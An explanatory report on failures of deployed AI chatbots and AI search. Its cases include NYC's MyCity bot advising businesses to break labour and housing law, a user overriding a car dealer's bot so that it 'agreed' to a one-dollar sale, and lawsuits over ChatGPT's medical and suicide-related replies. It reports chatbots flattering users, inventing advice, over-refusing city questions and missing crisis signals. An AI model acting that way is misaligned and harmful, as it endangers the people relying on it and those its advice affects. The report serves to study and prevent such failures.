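# Failures of Deployed AI Chatbots and AI Search: Who Must Moderate Answers and How Far Users Over-Trust Them

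## How chatbots and AI search produce answers, and what counts as a failure

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Airlines, shops and city governments put chatbots on their websites to handle enquiries, while general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini take questions on almost anything. Search engines now offer something similar. Google often places an AI Overview, a short summary that a model has written from web pages, above its ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than two billion users for these summaries.

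Some chatbots and AI search tools have advised businesses to break the law, given dangerous health advice or invented accusations against real companies. Such cases have led to disputes over who must moderate the answers and how far people believe answers they should doubt. To moderate here means to prevent, block, correct or follow up unacceptable answers. Both disputes depend on how the systems produce answers and what counts as a failure.

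### How a model writes an answer

Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model. The model's developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, then trains it further to give replies that people or automatic graders rate highly. To answer, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete, with no step that checks whether the answer is true.

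Training also helps explain hallucinations, which are claims a model generates with no support in its sources or in fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model that cannot separate true statements from plausible false ones will produce some of the false ones through ordinary statistical pressure. The usual tests make the problem worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A developer who tunes for the score therefore ends up with a model that guesses.

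A newly trained model is not set up for any particular task. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, sets the task in a system prompt, a block of instructions that software places before the user's words. The model produces its answer by continuing the combined text of the instructions and the question.

A model's training data goes out of date, so many services add a retrieval step. According to Google's guide for website owners, its ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, and the model uses them to write an answer with links to supporting pages. The model also generates extra searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google argues in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that its summaries generally do not hallucinate as other systems might,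 because they show only what good web results support. But it acknowledges that both AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, may misinterpret a web page or miss its context.

Chatbots can answer without searching the web, and models differ greatly in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on the same 1,000 questions, taken from chat histories that users had donated. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. On the questions where each model searched, searching raised the OpenAI model's average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of five, while Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. An AI judge gave these scores and came within a point of human raters only 67 to 77% of the time, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that searching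 made its answers worse. Even so, Claude searched often without a clear gain in factuality.

### Where developer, deployer and user act

Fell Outdoor is an invented online shop that sells tents and stoves. A developer has trained a model and set some rules that no business using it can switch off. Fell Outdoor, the deployer, pays for access to the model and writes a system prompt ("answer questions about our products and orders, and about nothing else"). It connects the bot to its product pages and returns policy and puts a chat window on its site, where the user types a question.

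Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a tent, and the bot answers sixty days when the shop allows thirty. Perhaps the shop left last year's policy on its server and the model summarised it correctly. Perhaps the server holds only the current policy and the model produced "sixty" anyway. Or the customer may have spent ten minutes telling the bot to agree with her. A screenshot of the answer won't show who was at fault, because the text is the same in each case.

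Companies use different words for these parties. Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls them "developers", which can be confusing. It ranks OpenAI's hard rules first, then these businesses' instructions, then the user's. Truthfulness is a default that an explicit instruction can override, not a hard rule. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and that its products include more than the model, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

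A deployer's instructions affect what a model does, but in one test of web search the model itself made more difference. Amani and colleagues took system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered from OpenAI's products and swapped the passages on web search between models. The model o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 questions under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini.

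The chain often has more than three links. A small shop may buy its chatbot from a software vendor, which buys access to a model from another company. The chain is sometimes shorter, as with AI Overviews, where Google is both developer and deployer. Here, "provider" means the company or public body that offers the service the user sees.

### Four kinds of failure

An answer is *false* if its claims do not match the facts. It is *ungrounded* if the sources it links to do not support it. It is *harmful* if it injures the person asking, or the person or company it is about, or puts them at serious risk. It is *unlawful* if giving it breaks the law, or if a user would break the law by following it.

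Calling a chatbot's answer "unlawful" can mean that following it is illegal or that publishing it is. New York City's chatbot for businesses advised users to break housing and labour laws, according to *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Following such advice is illegal, but that does not settle whether the city broke any law by publishing it.

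People tend to run all four together under "the AI got it wrong". Some replies from Fell Outdoor's bot show how they come apart.

| The bot's reply | The facts | False? | Ungrounded? | Harmful? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tent weighs 2.1 kg." | Correct, but the link leads to washing instructions with no mention of weight | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, the stove will stay lit inside a closed tent." | Correct, and the linked manual supports it; the fumes can kill | No | No | Yes | Depends on product safety law |
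| "This model first went on sale in 2014." | It was 2016; the linked page has a misprint | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Your neighbour's parcel went to 12 Mill Lane." | Correct, and the linked order record supports it | No | No | Possibly | Yes, where privacy law forbids the disclosure |

A fact-checker would miss only the reply about the stove, because every word of it is accurate, yet a customer who acts on it may die. The misprinted date is a false statement copied faithfully from its source, and it harms nobody.

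Groundedness is useful because a reader can check it by following the link. It also correlates with truth, though far from perfectly. In the ChatGPT answers that Amani and colleagues examined, claims supported by the citation beside them averaged 3.47 out of five for factuality, while claims not supported by any page the search had returned averaged 2.84. Depending on the system and the setting, between 14 and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not link to. These claims are ungrounded by the definition above, and the reader had no way of knowing that the system had a source for them.

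### Hard cases

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, briefly became famous when its chatbot "agreed" to sell a new car for one dollar. The bot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, a company that sells software to car dealerships. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), collected in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, explains that the user first instructed the bot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The report notes that the offer was not legally binding.

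The reply was false by the report's definitions, but it did little harm, since the user knew what he was doing and the dealer did not lose a car. It should still count as a failure, because the bot ran on the dealer's site in the dealer's name, and a thief might be able to exploit the same weakness that let a prankster rewrite its task. But the user wrote the offer himself and the bot only repeated it, so the provocation should be recorded alongside the failure. A provoked failure is evidence of how well a system resists misuse, but poor evidence of what ordinary customers receive. Fullpath's chief executive told Business Insider that people had tried for hours to provoke the bot and mostly failed, and that it disclosed no confidential data. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reporter reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often rejected the silly requests.

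Another customer got the same bot to write computer code. That reply may have been correct, harmless and lawful, but it was outside the bot's task, which is a nuisance and an expense for the deployer. None of the four kinds of failure covers this case.

The one-dollar offer was a provocation because the user wanted the absurd answer for its own sake and did not believe it. Persistence alone would not have made it one, since a person in distress may also press a chatbot for hours and mean everything they say.

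Leading questions are harder to judge, because people often ask them in good faith. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". Both responses could be true and well grounded yet leave readers with opposite impressions. Google says ordinary search behaves the same way, since its systems try to return what is relevant to the question as worded. That defence seems fair for matters of taste, but not for questions with a false premise. If a customer asks Fell Outdoor's bot why the company's tents are fireproof when they aren't, and the bot credits a special coating, the answer is false however the customer phrased the question.

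An answer can be right for most people and wrong for the person who asked. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy asks whether a shop's energy bars make a good breakfast before a climb, and the bot says yes. If she mentioned the allergy, this is a plain failure. If she did not, the answer is still right for people in general, but it puts her in danger. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the conversation and rarely has full information about the user's situation. A fair test should probably consider both the information the system had and what the deployer could foresee. Food makers, for example, print allergy warnings because they know some buyers will need them. Sometimes what the deployer could foresee is enough to settle the case. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating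 disorders to diet. Many callers to a general health line could hear that advice safely, but whoever sets up a helpline for eating disorders knows who will be calling. Calling an answer harmful describes its effect, and a separate argument is needed to show that someone is to blame.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A journalist's published exchange with a chatbot shows that the system can produce those replies, which is often enough to establish that something needs fixing. It cannot show how often the fault occurs, because journalists choose questions they suspect will cause trouble and print the replies that did. In the Chevrolet case, for example, the screenshots that spread online showed successful attempts to make the chatbot misbehave and left out the failed ones recorded in Fullpath's logs.

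An audit puts a fixed set of questions to a system and marks all the answers by one rule. This gives a failure rate, but only for those questions, on those dates and by that rule. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and compared the claims in the resulting AI summaries with the linked pages, which contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address a further 7.0%. A claim that the page does not address may still be true, and may even have support in text that the researchers' software could not collect. Trending searches also don't represent all searches. An audit of this design measures whether sources support a summary, not whether the summary is true or whether anyone acted on it.

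Court complaints contain one side's allegations. A chat log attached to a complaint may be good evidence of what a bot wrote, but the claim that the bot's words caused an injury still needs proof. The number of complaints is also a limited guide to harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, notes about its own index of AI incidents that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm. A judgment carries more weight because a court has heard both sides and made findings. But it covers one dispute under one country's law, and settled cases usually produce no findings.

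Incident databases collect reports from many sources, mostly the news. Richards and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry may record an accusation or a near miss. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. Its entry on the New York chatbot treats the harm as having already happened because users received wrong information that "could lead to" legal or personal consequences, though it identifies nobody who suffered them.

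It is tempting to read a rising count in such a database as a rising failure rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why that does not work. A raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful failures per use × share of those failures that reach the database

If the count doubles, any of the three may have changed. The last is the hardest to measure. Somebody must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. Cases are lost at each step, some kinds more often than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with company filings, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) says they also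 tend to miss harms that build up slowly, because they define an incident as a single event. Public attention can raise the count instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how reports increase when interest in AI surges, and how they may decline again as the technology becomes routine.

In a worked case, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm in conversations with US users who sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a bad response from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of database entries per bad response rose about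 3.6 times. The database count alone would have suggested a sixfold deterioration, even though the chatbots became safer per conversation.

The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations to every such conversation on every platform, which probably makes both rates too high. The researchers' model also gives only a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew. The point about counting holds despite this uncertainty. Even the choice of database changes the total. When the researchers wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Mengesha and colleagues use such records as a lower bound on harm, but only with care. They found 77 matches on self-harm for 2025 in the OECD monitor, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

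## Advice that would break the law or cost people their rights

In New York City, landlords generally may not reject applicants because they plan to pay with a housing voucher, a government subsidy that covers much of a poorer tenant's rent. If a chatbot says landlords don't have to accept vouchers, it advises landlords to break the law and misinforms tenants about their rights.

A tenant who believes the advice may stop applying for flats he was entitled to rent. A landlord who follows it risks a penalty of up to $250,000 for each wilful violation, according to the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Source of Income Discrimination* (2023), a guide for tenants' advocates. The applicant she turns away loses a home, though he never saw the chatbot and has no way of knowing that it played a part.

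This sort of harm is hard for providers to notice. The landlord got the answer she probably wanted, so she has little reason to report it, and the applicant will blame the landlord. A provider that relies on user ratings to find errors will tend to miss advice that hurts workers and tenants.

A chatbot can also overstate a user's rights, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement travel. The user may then spend money he otherwise wouldn't have.

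### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-documented case is a New York City chatbot that Mayor Eric Adams launched in October 2023, alongside a plan for using AI in city government. (The city comptroller's later audit dates the launch to September.) The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. It was supposed to help business owners comply with regulations and avoid fines, using "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

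Five months later The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, asked the chatbot questions that a small employer or landlord might ask. It published the results in March 2024 in an investigation titled *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The following week the Associated Press tried more questions, including some about firing workers, and Offenhartz (2024) reported the answers in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*.

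| Subject | The bot's answer | The law | Who loses if a business follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer may take a cut of workers' tips | State law forbids employers to demand or keep any part of them | Workers |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | City law requires landlords to accept them, except in some small or shared homes where the landlord's family lives | Tenants |
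| Cash | A restaurant may go cash-free | A city law of 2020 requires shops and food businesses to take cash in person, with narrow exceptions | Customers without bank accounts |
| Dismissal | An employer may fire someone who complains of sexual harassment, does not disclose a pregnancy or refuses to cut their dreadlocks | City law bans retaliation for opposing harassment and discrimination over pregnancy; state law bans discrimination over hairstyles associated with race | Workers |

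All of this law is easy to find in official sources. The New York State Senate's *Section 196-D Gratuities* bans employers from taking workers' tips in its first sentence. The city's guide to vouchers dates from March 2023, before the bot's launch, and the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *New York City Human Rights Law* (2022) tells employers that pregnancy is a protected ground. A factsheet from the same commission gives firing as an example of illegal retaliation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* explains the duty to take cash, and a poster from the New York State Division of Human Rights covers hairstyles.

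The bot could give wrong answers even when it cited an official page, as its reply about tips shows. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the reply, which began with yes, correctly said that employers must report the tips their staff declare, and concluded, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion". It then linked to the city's page on payroll and tip reporting, which does not address whether employers may take tips. The answer was false and ungrounded, but the link would have made it look well sourced to a busy restaurant owner.

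Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, ran her own tests after The Markup contacted her. The bot told her that a landlord could legally lock a tenant out and that no restrictions applied to residential rents. Landlords cannot legally lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised. The Markup also got wrong answers about notice of scheduling changes and concealing the price of funeral services, and found similar errors in other languages.

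The bot's replies varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the bot had been right half the time, with each reply independent of the others, all ten answers would have been wrong in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. So this error was not a rare one that a reporter had found by asking repeatedly, although the test doesn't show the bot's overall error rate.

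Nobody has shown that a business acted on the advice, and The Markup acknowledged that this was hard to know. Its closest evidence came from the director of a restaurant association, who said a business owner had warned him about inaccuracies. The article also mentions a lawsuit accusing a property management company of using a chatbot to deny leases to people with housing vouchers. If the allegation is right, that chatbot carried out the discrimination itself.

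### A disclaimer in place of a shutdown

Four days after the investigation appeared, Adams said the bot would stay online. The city instead changed the warning on the bot's page, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The original page had said the bot was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. The new version called the bot a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. A reporter then asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

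Adams acknowledged that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but argued that live use is how engineers find faults. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to MapQuest, an early online map service that made bad mistakes at first but improved. A spokesperson for the city's technology office said the pilot had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers.

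This defence has some merit, because the public phrases questions in ways that no test team would think of, and a business owner who cannot reach an official may otherwise rely on a guess. But Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington told Offenhartz that people place a different level of trust in government, so officials should consider what happens to someone who follows bad advice. Kevin Kim, a city commissioner whose department worked on the bot, had made a similar point that March when he said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government."

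The MapQuest comparison also fails because a driver with bad directions soon finds that the road is not there. People ask whether something is legal because they don't know, so a restaurant owner who starts keeping tips may see no sign of a mistake until a worker complains or an inspector calls. Testers could have found the errors on tips and vouchers before the public did, since these were among the first questions a tester might try.

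Other cities had chosen a narrower design. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content its chatbots drew on and did not use large language models. Such a bot can answer far fewer questions, but staff can review every answer before the public sees it.

### Almost two more years of use

The bot had plenty of time to improve through live use. The Markup later reported that officials had improved some answers and also appeared to have limited the kinds of questions the bot would accept. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) then examined the bot's performance in the summer of 2025.

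The technology office told the auditors that the bot was consistently more than 95% accurate, but it had calculated this from the prompts its system recorded, not from all the questions users asked. Using all the questions, the auditors got weekly accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Their figures still relied on the office's own marking, and the office's accuracy rate left out answers it had classed as having "room for improvement".

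The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked the bot more than 2,200 questions in July and August and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while the office said that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures are consistent with those 50 negative ratings. The office's calculation counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, as the auditors objected, but people who rate answers are probably not typical users. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a user can be pleased with a wrong answer.

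Many of the faults in the audit were over-refusals, where a system declines a harmless request. When users asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, the bot replied that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", although all three are city government topics. The office reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered, and the bot failed to answer 23 of them, all about government services and programmes. Over-refusal does less damage than telling an employer to take tips, but a bot for business owners is not much use if it cannot discuss business licences. The city may have prevented some wrong answers while causing the bot to refuse questions it should have answered.

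Small changes in wording also affected the bot's answers. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, might get worse answers. Officials replied that generative AI may not always be consistent and that they had no plans to take the bot out of beta.

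The audit gives no results for tips, vouchers or dismissal, so it does not show whether the most harmful answers had stopped. It recommended structured tests in which people deliberately look for flaws. The office disagreed, saying it already ran such tests, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

In late January 2026, while explaining a $12 billion budget shortfall, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that building the bot's foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that its running costs were unclear. The whole MyCity project had cost more than $100 million. By 4 February, 22 months after The Markup's investigation, the bot was offline and a notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's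 government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that Mamdani had got rid of it.

Mamdani's administration has since proposed regulating chatbots that businesses run. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, describes a rule proposed in October that would require companies to disclose automated customer service and offer customers a person to talk to. Their systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers, which the city's own bot would have had trouble doing.

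### Why official rules are hard for a chatbot

Other chatbots besides New York's have misstated rules. Offenhartz noted that by April 2024 the tax software companies TurboTax and H&R Block had both faced criticism for chatbots that gave bad tax advice.

Many official rules have exceptions that depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned. A New York City landlord may refuse a housing voucher if she or a relative lives in the building, it houses no more than two families, she did not advertise the flat publicly, and the flat receives no public assistance. Another exception covers a room in the landlord's own home. The ban on employers taking tips does not apply to hat and coat checking, and it allows waiters to share tips with busboys. Employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, which is easily confused with keeping them. A simple yes or no will therefore be wrong for some users,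 so a careful adviser would first ask about their circumstances.

Rules also change, sometimes more than once in a year. New York State and New York City have separate bans on refusing voucher holders. An appeal court held the state ban unconstitutional on 5 March 2026, according to the law firm Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026). The state's highest court reversed that decision on 23 November, according to Brand's *New York's highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters* (2026). A model whose training data ended that summer would have learned that the state ban was unconstitutional. Its answers might also have confused the state's law with the city's, which landlords were by then challenging too, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026).

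Officials can change their interpretation of a law without changing its text. New York City's cash rule exempts internet transactions unless the customer pays on the premises, and earlier interpretations may have let some businesses insist on payment by app. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection rejected those interpretations in May in its *Guidance for Food Stores and Retail Establishments* (2026). A coffee shop that makes customers at the counter pay through an app now breaks the law and faces a fine of up to $1,000 for a first violation. A chatbot that had learned the old interpretation could quote the statute accurately and still give the shop bad advice. The state has also introduced its own cash law, which lets stores refuse bills larger than $20, according to Advertising Law Updates' *New York Law Requiring Retailers to Accept Cash Goes Into Effect*.

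Access to current web pages helps only if the model searches for them, and one model that Amani and colleagues tested seldom did. The pages can also conflict. An undated leaflet from the NYC Commission on Human Rights states that a landlord with six or more units must accept rental assistance, but the agency's March 2023 guide has no such threshold. If the owner of a four-unit building, who lives elsewhere, asked about vouchers, a chatbot that retrieved the leaflet could tell her that the duty does not apply to her. That answer would be false under the 2023 guide, even though it would link to an official source that appears to support it.

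Several of the New York bot's worst answers claimed that no rule existed. It said there were no restrictions on rent, no requirement to accept cash and no regulations on telling staff about scheduling changes. One plausible cause is that the search step returned no page with the relevant rule and the model took this to mean there was none. Confirming that no rule exists requires checking everywhere it might be, so when the search finds nothing, the accurate reply is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this reply.

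The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "How much of my workers' tips can I keep?" presupposes that the employer may keep some, and a model that simply answers the question accepts that premise. The Markup asked more neutrally whether an employer could take a cut, and the bot still said yes. A model will learn to agree with users if the people who rate its replies during training prefer agreeable answers.

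The New York answers partly fit that explanation. The bot said a restaurant could refuse cash and could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. It also said landlords did not have to take vouchers, which is what a reluctant landlord would want to hear. But it told a tenants' lawyer that New Yorkers could not withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, which is not the answer a tenant would hope for. Journalists and annoyed users picked these examples, so the examples cannot show how strong the tendency was.

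A newer model would probably not conclude from a page about reporting tips that employers may take them. The MyCity figures cannot confirm this, because the audit did not compare models and the city kept updating the data behind the bot. Even an excellent model would still have to ask a landlord where she lives and how many families share the building, if she hadn't said, before telling her whether she may refuse a voucher.

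## Dangerous health advice and conversations with people in crisis

People now ask chatbots health questions that they once took to a search engine or a pharmacist, and some tell chatbots about loneliness or thoughts of suicide. A single wrong answer to a health question can injure someone who acts on it. A conversation that lasts for weeks can also strengthen a delusion or a wish to die, even if most of the chatbot's replies look kind.

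A provider can have doctors check a chatbot's replies for wrong answers, then correct or block the ones that fail. In a long conversation, the warning sign is often a change across messages, so a safeguard has to consider many of them together. A long conversation also gives the safeguard more chances to fail. If a chatbot had a 99% chance of handling each sensitive message properly, independently of the others, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 of them without a mistake. Refusing to answer is often safe when someone asks about a dose, but it may do harm when someone has just said that they want to die.

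### A wrong answer to one question

A 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

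Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but they never saw the patient's chat, so ChatGPT's part in it rests on his account. When they asked an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The reply may have been chemically correct, since bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, but a pharmacist would have asked what the substitute was for.

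Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot that Richards and colleagues mention, failed for a different reason. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered it as a prevention programme. The original version chose from replies that specialists had written in advance, and a randomised trial with about 700 women provided good evidence for it. Women who used the chatbot worried less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list. In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell published replies in which Tessa recommended dieting. NEDA took the chatbot offline and admitted that Tessa might have given harmful information.

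Wells (2023), in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*, traced the change to Cass, the company that ran the software, which had added generative AI to the bot's question-and-answer feature. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the upgrade, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had consulted the charity and that it would not have approved. The trial had tested a version that could not generate its own answers, so its good results did not carry over to the upgraded bot.

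Emergencies are a harder test because the right answer depends on how urgent the symptoms are. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied each case in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's sex or adding a relative's opinion, and collected 960 replies. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the doctors' standard required. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients who had a dangerous complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was failing, to see a doctor within a day or two.

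When a relative or friend in the case played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in borderline cases rose about twelvefold, mostly towards less urgent care. The plausible range was about four to 37 times, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The crisis message for suicidal users appeared inconsistently, and it appeared more often when users described no specific plan than when they described one, the opposite of what should happen.

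The 52% is a share of difficult written test cases, not of real emergencies. It cannot show whether people do worse with the chatbot than with a search engine or their own judgement. Real patients may also leave out the most important symptom, whereas the written cases include it.

### Advice that builds up over weeks

Two lawsuits from 2026 fall between cases involving a single wrong answer and those involving a crisis conversation. In both, the user received medical advice over hundreds of messages from a chatbot they had come to rely on.

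Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy, died suddenly. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026) summarises the complaint and an investigation by the New York Times. Amazon was laying Wan off, and she had until mid-February to find another job or leave the United States. She feared that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. ChatGPT told her that taking less of it was reasonable and entirely feasible.

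In early February, Wan fell silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, possibly because of a seizure. When she described this to ChatGPT the next day, it told her not to worry too much about her health. According to the complaint, she died on 12 February. The family's lawyers say that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that her blood contained far less of the drug than doctors normally aim for. Her neurologist told the newspaper that, given her history, he would not have considered even reducing her dose.

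*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan had used ChatGPT since 2023 and regarded it "as a friend". By 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week. She had earlier asked about cutting down an antidepressant without telling her doctor, and the chatbot approved, calling this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard the term. If the chatbot invented both the term and the practice, its hallucination made a risky choice sound like an accepted one.

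OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Its spokesperson said that the company withdrew GPT-4o, the model involved, from ChatGPT's consumer apps on 13 February and that newer models were better at recognising urgent situations. The parents also allege that safeguards were weaker in Chinese, the language Wan used, and that OpenAI did not warn her. Anyone could test the claim about weaker safeguards by asking a model the same questions in both languages, but the withdrawal of GPT-4o makes it harder to test the model she used.

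The other plaintiff, Scott Winters, is a 55-year-old pastor in Florida who survived. According to his lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), he had seen several doctors since 2022 and felt that they dismissed his symptoms. When he asked ChatGPT about numbness in October 2024, it answered and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that as he used it more, it gave such advice less often and began to offer its own diagnoses and treatment plans.

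In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced Winters to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT attributed his dizziness to a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It also referred to his faith in its replies. On 13 July an ambulance took him to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs. He alleges that hours earlier the chatbot had told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous.

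The hospital records quoted in the complaint give the claim some outside support. One doctor rejected the nervous-system diagnosis, and Winters's occupational therapists noted "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". They would have relied partly on what Winters told them, so the notes are better evidence that the diagnosis was wrong than that ChatGPT caused the clots. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care.

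That warning is sound, but it is a weak defence if the product behaved like a doctor. Winters's account, if accurate, also shows the limits of testing one question at a time. A tester who opened a new chat and asked about numbness might get the careful answer Winters got in October 2024, but would learn nothing about the answers he received the following June.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm's complaint, Edelson's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes at length from his chats. He began by asking about geometry and chemistry. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and numbness, and then about suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

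They also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages and images for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 of the messages in his chats, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the parents say ChatGPT never ended a conversation or started any emergency procedure.

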